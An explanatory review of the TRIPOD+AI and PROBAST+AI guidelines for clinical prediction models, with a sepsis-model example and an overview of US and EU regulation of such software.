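TRIPOD is the main guideline for articles about diagnostic and prognostic prediction models. The first version, from 2015, set minimum standards mainly for regression models. Collins, Moons and colleagues replaced it in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) with a 27-item checklist that covers both regression and machine learning. They put 65 candidate items to a panel that included researchers, clinicians, regulators and patients. They argue that readers cannot judge, test or use a model without complete reporting,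 and that a vague article may hide flaws that could harm patients. A companion document, *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), explains each item.

Item 9a covers the initial choice of predictors. Authors should state whether they took their candidates from earlier studies, from clinicians or from whatever the database contained, and why they dropped any before building the model, for example because of missing values or because a link with the outcome seemed implausible. A clinician can then find out whether the developers of a heart-attack model tested smoking or had no data on it, which is not clear from the formula alone. But developers who report that they used every variable in the database can comply with item 9a even if the database did not record smoking, although Wyatt and Altman would have considered such a model foolish.

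Under item 9b, authors should define every predictor, including its units and categories, and explain how and when it was measured. The expanded checklist adds that predictors should be measured no later than the moment of prediction, which rules out discharge codes. For predictors that depend on judgement, such as the ASA class, item 9c calls for the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics, and any training they needed. The item does not cover agreement between assessors, so a doctor who struggles to choose between two ASA grades would learn who assigned them in the study but not how often those people disagreed.

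Item 11 comes closest to requiring a written justification for an omission. Authors report how many values were missing for each predictor they considered, and give reasons if they left out patients or predictors because of missing values. This works for a predictor that the developers had and dropped, but less well for comorbidity, which PREDICT omits and the English cancer registry does not record at all. Grootes and colleagues explained that omission, but authors who wrote only that they had used the registry's variables could probably claim to have followed items 9a and 11. Neither item requires an estimate of the resulting error, so authors could comply without telling doctors that predicted five-year survival was 14 percentage points too high for older women with three other illnesses.

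Item 12e requires authors to specify every performance measure they used. Under the expanded checklist, these should include at least discrimination and calibration, with a calibration plot. Item 23a adds confidence intervals and results for key groups, such as each sex or ethnic group. An article that gives only a C statistic therefore does not meet these requirements. Item 16 helps clinicians judge whether a study's patients resemble their own, because it requires authors to identify differences in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors between the development data and the test data.

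These items set no minimum for any measure and do not require external validation. Authors could satisfy every item with a model that had a C statistic of 0.55 and was tested only by bootstrapping, as long as they discussed what further evaluation it needed. Authors also choose which groups are "key". If the Boston sepsis study had reported results by sex and race but not by age, geriatricians would not have learned that the model performed worse in older patients.

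Under Item 14, authors should describe any approaches they used to address fairness and give their reasons. The item doesn't specify whether race should be a predictor, so the developers of PREVENT, who left race out, and those of QRISK, who included ethnicity, could both comply by explaining their choice. The word "any" also seems to mean that authors who did nothing about fairness have nothing to describe. Item 8a may be more useful, because authors must report whether staff assessed the outcome in the same way in different social groups. But authors can report only the differences they know about, and when doctors overlook a heart attack in a woman, there is no record that they did.

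Under item 22, authors should publish whatever another researcher needs to calculate a prediction, such as the equation for a regression model or the code or software for a random forest. If they cannot release the model, for instance for commercial reasons, they should report this and state any conditions for access. A company could therefore follow the guideline without releasing its model. Item 12c requires a rationale for the type of model, but the checklist has no item on how easily a doctor can follow the calculation or on explaining individual predictions.

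Two further items concern use on the ward. Under item 27a, authors should explain what to do when a predictor is unavailable or of poor quality. If they suggest imputing it, they should have tested that method too. Many clinicians in the Utrecht study would have wanted this information, since they were uncomfortable with imputed values for blood pressure or diabetes. Under item 27b, authors should describe what users have to do and what expertise users need. Authors do not have to report how long the model takes to use.

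### PROBAST+AI: how readers can judge a model

*PROBAST* (2019), the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool, gave readers 20 questions for judging a study. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) updated it for machine learning in *PROBAST+AI*. They surveyed experts and other interested people in three rounds, with 95 to 144 respondents in each, and settled the final version after a meeting of 26 people. *PROBAST+AI* has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. Both sets cover participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. The assessor answers each question with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information".

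Moons and colleagues use "low quality" to describe a poorly built model and "high risk of bias" to describe a test that gives a misleading impression of a model's accuracy. They compare developing a model to manufacturing a drug, which happens once, while researchers can test the product many times. A low risk of bias means that the test result is trustworthy, not that the model is good. For example, if a careful study finds that a model has a C statistic of 0.60, readers can be confident that the model is mediocre.

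The tool has four questions about predictors, which are the same for building and testing:

- Did researchers define and assess the predictors in a similar way for all participants? They did not if one hospital recorded a patient's usual blood pressure and another the lowest reading of the day.
- Did they prepare the data similarly for everyone? This matters most for images, which software often rescales before a model uses them.
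- Did the people who assessed the predictors do so without knowing the outcome? A doctor who knows that a patient died may judge the earlier signs to have been worse.
- Are the model's predictors available at the time when clinicians are meant to use it?

None of these questions is about whether a relevant predictor is missing. A heart-attack model based only on height and eye colour could get a yes to all four. Assessors also judge whether the predictors suit their own intended use, but they consider only how the included predictors are defined, prepared and timed.

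The lack of a question about missing predictors can be defended where the tool deals with bias. Leaving out comorbidity makes predictions worse, but a sound validation study will measure how much worse. In the invented hospital with comorbidity data, the model based on age had a C statistic of 0.60, and a study that reported 0.60 would be accurate. The omission is harder to defend in the questions about quality, because a developer who ignores a strong and easily measured predictor has built a worse model than necessary. Moons and colleagues describe their questions as the minimum and allow assessors to consider other points, so a clinician can add a question about missing predictors, but other assessors may not.

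The remaining questions address accuracy more directly. For development, they cover sample size, the handling of continuous and categorical predictors, missing data, overfitting and class imbalance, where one outcome is much more common than the other. Some developers correct for class imbalance by discarding patients without the outcome until both groups are the same size, which distorts calibration. Suppose that 5% of patients develop sepsis and the developers keep only one in 19 of the others. This multiplies the odds of sepsis in the data by 19. A patient with a true risk of 5% then gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a true risk of 1% gets 16%. The ranking of patients, and hence the C statistic, need not change. The tool therefore includes a question on whether the developers recalibrated the model afterwards.

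When assessing how a model was tested, assessors check that researchers did not rely only on apparent performance and that they kept the test data separate from the development data. Researchers who used bootstrapping or cross-validation should have repeated every model-building step. Finally, assessors check whether researchers measured performance appropriately, for example by calibration, discrimination and net benefit.

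### Selecting predictors and keeping established ones

The 2019 version of PROBAST had a question about whether model developers avoided selecting predictors by univariable analysis (*Supplementary material 3 PROBAST (prediction model risk of bias assessment tool) statement*), but the new version does not. In *PROBAST+AI*, a Chinese commentary on the tool, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suggest that the question no longer suited machine-learning methods, many of which do not screen predictors this way. This is their interpretation, as the tool's developers did not give a reason.

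In their reading, univariable screening now falls under the question on overfitting. An assessor can answer yes if the sample was large for the complexity of the model, if the developers shrank the weights, or if they avoided choosing predictors from the data without a penalty. Univariable screening in a large sample could therefore pass. That is reasonable if overfitting is the only concern, but even in a large sample, screening can discard a predictor that matters only after adjustment for age.

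The expanded checklist for TRIPOD+AI does not advise developers to keep well-established predictors regardless of their p values, and neither version of PROBAST has a question about it. Researchers do give this advice elsewhere. *Systematic review of prognostic models in Parkinson’s disease* found that most studies had selected predictors inappropriately, and repeats a recommendation to include known clinically important predictors regardless of statistical significance. Its reasons are statistical, such as overfitting.

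The recommendation would meet part of the clinicians' demand. It would have kept diabetes in the hypothetical study that dropped it with a p value of 0.12. It offers less support to clinicians who want to include a new biomarker with little research behind it, and it cannot help if the data do not include the predictor, as with comorbidity in PREDICT.

### An example: a sepsis model

Zou and colleagues applied the new tool to a machine-learning model that predicts severe sepsis up to 48 hours ahead. Its developers used existing hospital records, with a sample of 489,850 for development and 13,581 from another hospital for external validation. The ratings were:

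| Area | Quality of development | Risk of bias in testing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants and data | Low | High | Hospitals had not collected the records for this purpose |
| Predictors | Unclear | Unclear | The article did not describe how the developers prepared the data |
| Outcome | High | Low | The developers used a suitable definition of sepsis |
| Analysis | High | High | The article reported discrimination but not calibration |

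Overall, the model was rated low for quality and high for risk of bias. The missing calibration results are a serious gap, because without them nobody can tell whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. The objection to the records is more debatable. Zou and colleagues consider that data from routine care or registries will usually fail the question on study design, but that objection would also apply to many of the models doctors use most, including PREDICT and QRISK. They also mark down a whole area for almost any "no", whereas Moons and colleagues state that one "no" need not lower the rating of the whole area. Another assessor could therefore rate the participants and data more favourably.

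The continuous predictors that Zou and colleagues name are age, heart rate, two blood pressure readings, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation. They do not name blood lactate, although it is consistently associated with sepsis. There may be a good reason to leave it out, since an order for the test can reveal that a doctor suspects sepsis. A clinician deciding whether to trust the model would want to know whether the developers had considered this, but PROBAST+AI does not require an assessor to ask.

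### Clinicians' demands compared with the two tools

The table sets the demands from the interviews and surveys against the items in each tool.

| What clinicians want | TRIPOD+AI (authors report) | PROBAST+AI (readers judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in patients like theirs | Who the patients were, how they differed from the development data, and results in key groups | Whether the participants were representative and suit the assessor's intended use |
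| Predicted risks that match outcomes | Calibration, preferably as a plot; no minimum standard | Whether researchers assessed calibration |
| Proof that the model improves care | Whether the model is ready for a trial or for use | No question about trials; net benefit is one example of a suitable measure |
| A calculation they can follow | The formula or code, or a statement that it is not available | No question |
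| A reason for each prediction | No item | No question |
| The predictors they expect | How the developers chose the initial candidates | No question |
| A reason for leaving a predictor out | Reasons for dropping candidates before modelling or because of missing values | No question |
| Clear definitions of the inputs | Definitions, units, timing and, for subjective predictors, who assessed them | Whether definitions were similar for all participants |
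| A quick, free and convenient tool | Restrictions on access, and the expertise users need | Whether the predictors are available in time |

Both tools are strongest on accuracy. PROBAST+AI is designed to judge whether a model is soundly built and its results are credible, so the gaps in the right-hand column are not failures of the tool. But a model with the best possible rating may still lack a predictor that clinicians consider essential, or be too slow for a ten-minute consultation.

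### Do researchers follow the guidance?

There is little evidence yet on adherence to TRIPOD+AI as a whole. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, by De Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, provides a scoring system that divides the guideline into 136 elements, which will let reviewers compare adherence across fields and years. For now, the best evidence comes from studies of single requirements. Reviews by Arshi, Dhiman, Hueting and their colleagues found that most articles omit the complete formula or a justification of the sample size, and many describe the model too poorly for anyone to test it. Nearly all of these articles predate TRIPOD+AI, and some predate the 2015 version, so the reviews show why authors need guidance but not whether the latest guidance works.

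Reviews of bias have also found common flaws in how prediction models are developed and tested. *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, a review of cancer research, used the 2019 tool to assess the development of 152 models. About half (51%) were developed with too few patients who had the outcome, and the developers of 46% handled missing data poorly. Moons and colleagues report that their own reviews consistently found that most studies of AI models were poorly conducted, with a high risk of bias in both development and testing.

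The risk of bias in prediction studies does not seem to be falling. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* examined 139 systematic reviews that used PROBAST and found that ratings had changed little over time, despite influential papers on better methods. It also found low agreement between assessors who rated the same studies. Assessors may have become stricter as methods improved, which would hide some progress. Because agreement is low, the reasons for a "high risk" label are more informative to a clinician than the label itself, and anyone can check some of them, such as whether a study reported calibration.

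The ratings are still informative. In *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021) used a short form of the tool and found that models rated at high risk of bias had poorer discrimination in new patients. A clinician choosing between two models for the same purpose, without local data on either, therefore has some reason to prefer the one with the better rating.

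### United States law

Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models as "largely unregulated". That is mostly true of a formula that a doctor finds in a journal and works out by hand, but software may legally be a medical device.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

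- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

The last condition resembles Wyatt and Altman's argument that a doctor can exercise judgement only if she can see how a model works. It does not prohibit black boxes, because a company whose software fails the condition can still sell it as a medical device if it meets the FDA's requirements. The FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Showing this does not always require a clinical trial, so clearance does not guarantee that a model improves care.

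The FDA's 2022 guidance explained how a company could meet the last condition. It recommended a plain-language description of the software's purpose, intended patients, inputs and logic, as well as the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unusual information about the individual patient. This covers much of what the Dutch breast cancer clinicians wanted to know. Such guidance gives the agency's view of the law and, unlike the Act, does not bind companies.

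The same document defined the exemption narrowly, excluding software that gives a risk score for a specific disease or supports an urgent decision. Under that definition, a sepsis alert would be a device even if doctors could inspect every weight in the model. The FDA revised the document in January 2026. Among other changes, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for some software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. Much of the published commentary still describes the earlier version, so developers should check their products against the 2026 text.

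A separate rule covers the models built into electronic health records, which are the ones most American hospitals encounter. The US health department issued it in January 2024 as part of its certification programme for record systems. From 2025, companies with certified systems had to give users access to 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive model they supplied. These include the model's purpose, its intended patients, uses to avoid, how well the development data represent the hospital's patients, and measures of accuracy and fairness. Companies must also disclose whether the model uses characteristics such as race, sex or social circumstances.

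This rule is closer to the clinicians' demands than the FDA's test is, because it applies whether or not the model is a device. But it requires only disclosure and does not require good results. For some attributes, including external validation, a company can comply by stating that no information is available. It also does not have to explain why it left a predictor out.

In December 2025, the department proposed removing the requirement for source attributes as part of wider cuts to its certification rules. A hospital that wants this information should therefore not depend on the rule, but can ask for it in its contract with the supplier.

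### European Union law

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or prognosis in individual patients. If doctors use its output to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment, the software usually belongs to at least class IIa, and to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent body must assess such software before the maker can add the CE mark. Hospitals that build software for their own patients can avoid many of these requirements under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs.

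To get the CE mark, the maker must show with clinical evidence that the software performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks, though this does not always require a randomised trial. The mark applies to the purpose and patients that the maker specified, so it does not show how accurate a model is in a particular hospital. The nurse specialists who rated the mark highly in the Dutch survey may have expected more from it than it can provide.

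The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including those that are medical devices and need an independent assessment. Their makers must use suitable and sufficiently representative data, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups of patients.

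These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028 at the latest. The transparency requirement does not rule out black boxes, and it leaves open whether a chart of SHAP values would be enough. Regulators have reason to be cautious about explanations, because clinicians who saw them in the experiments still followed a biased model.

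Neither American nor European law lists the predictors that a model must contain. The maker of a breast cancer calculator that omits comorbidity would have to show that it was accurate enough for its intended patients. If its predictions were too optimistic for women with several other illnesses, the maker could add comorbidity, warn doctors about the error or limit the intended use to healthier women. The last option might satisfy a regulator, but it would leave doctors without a model for many of their older patients.
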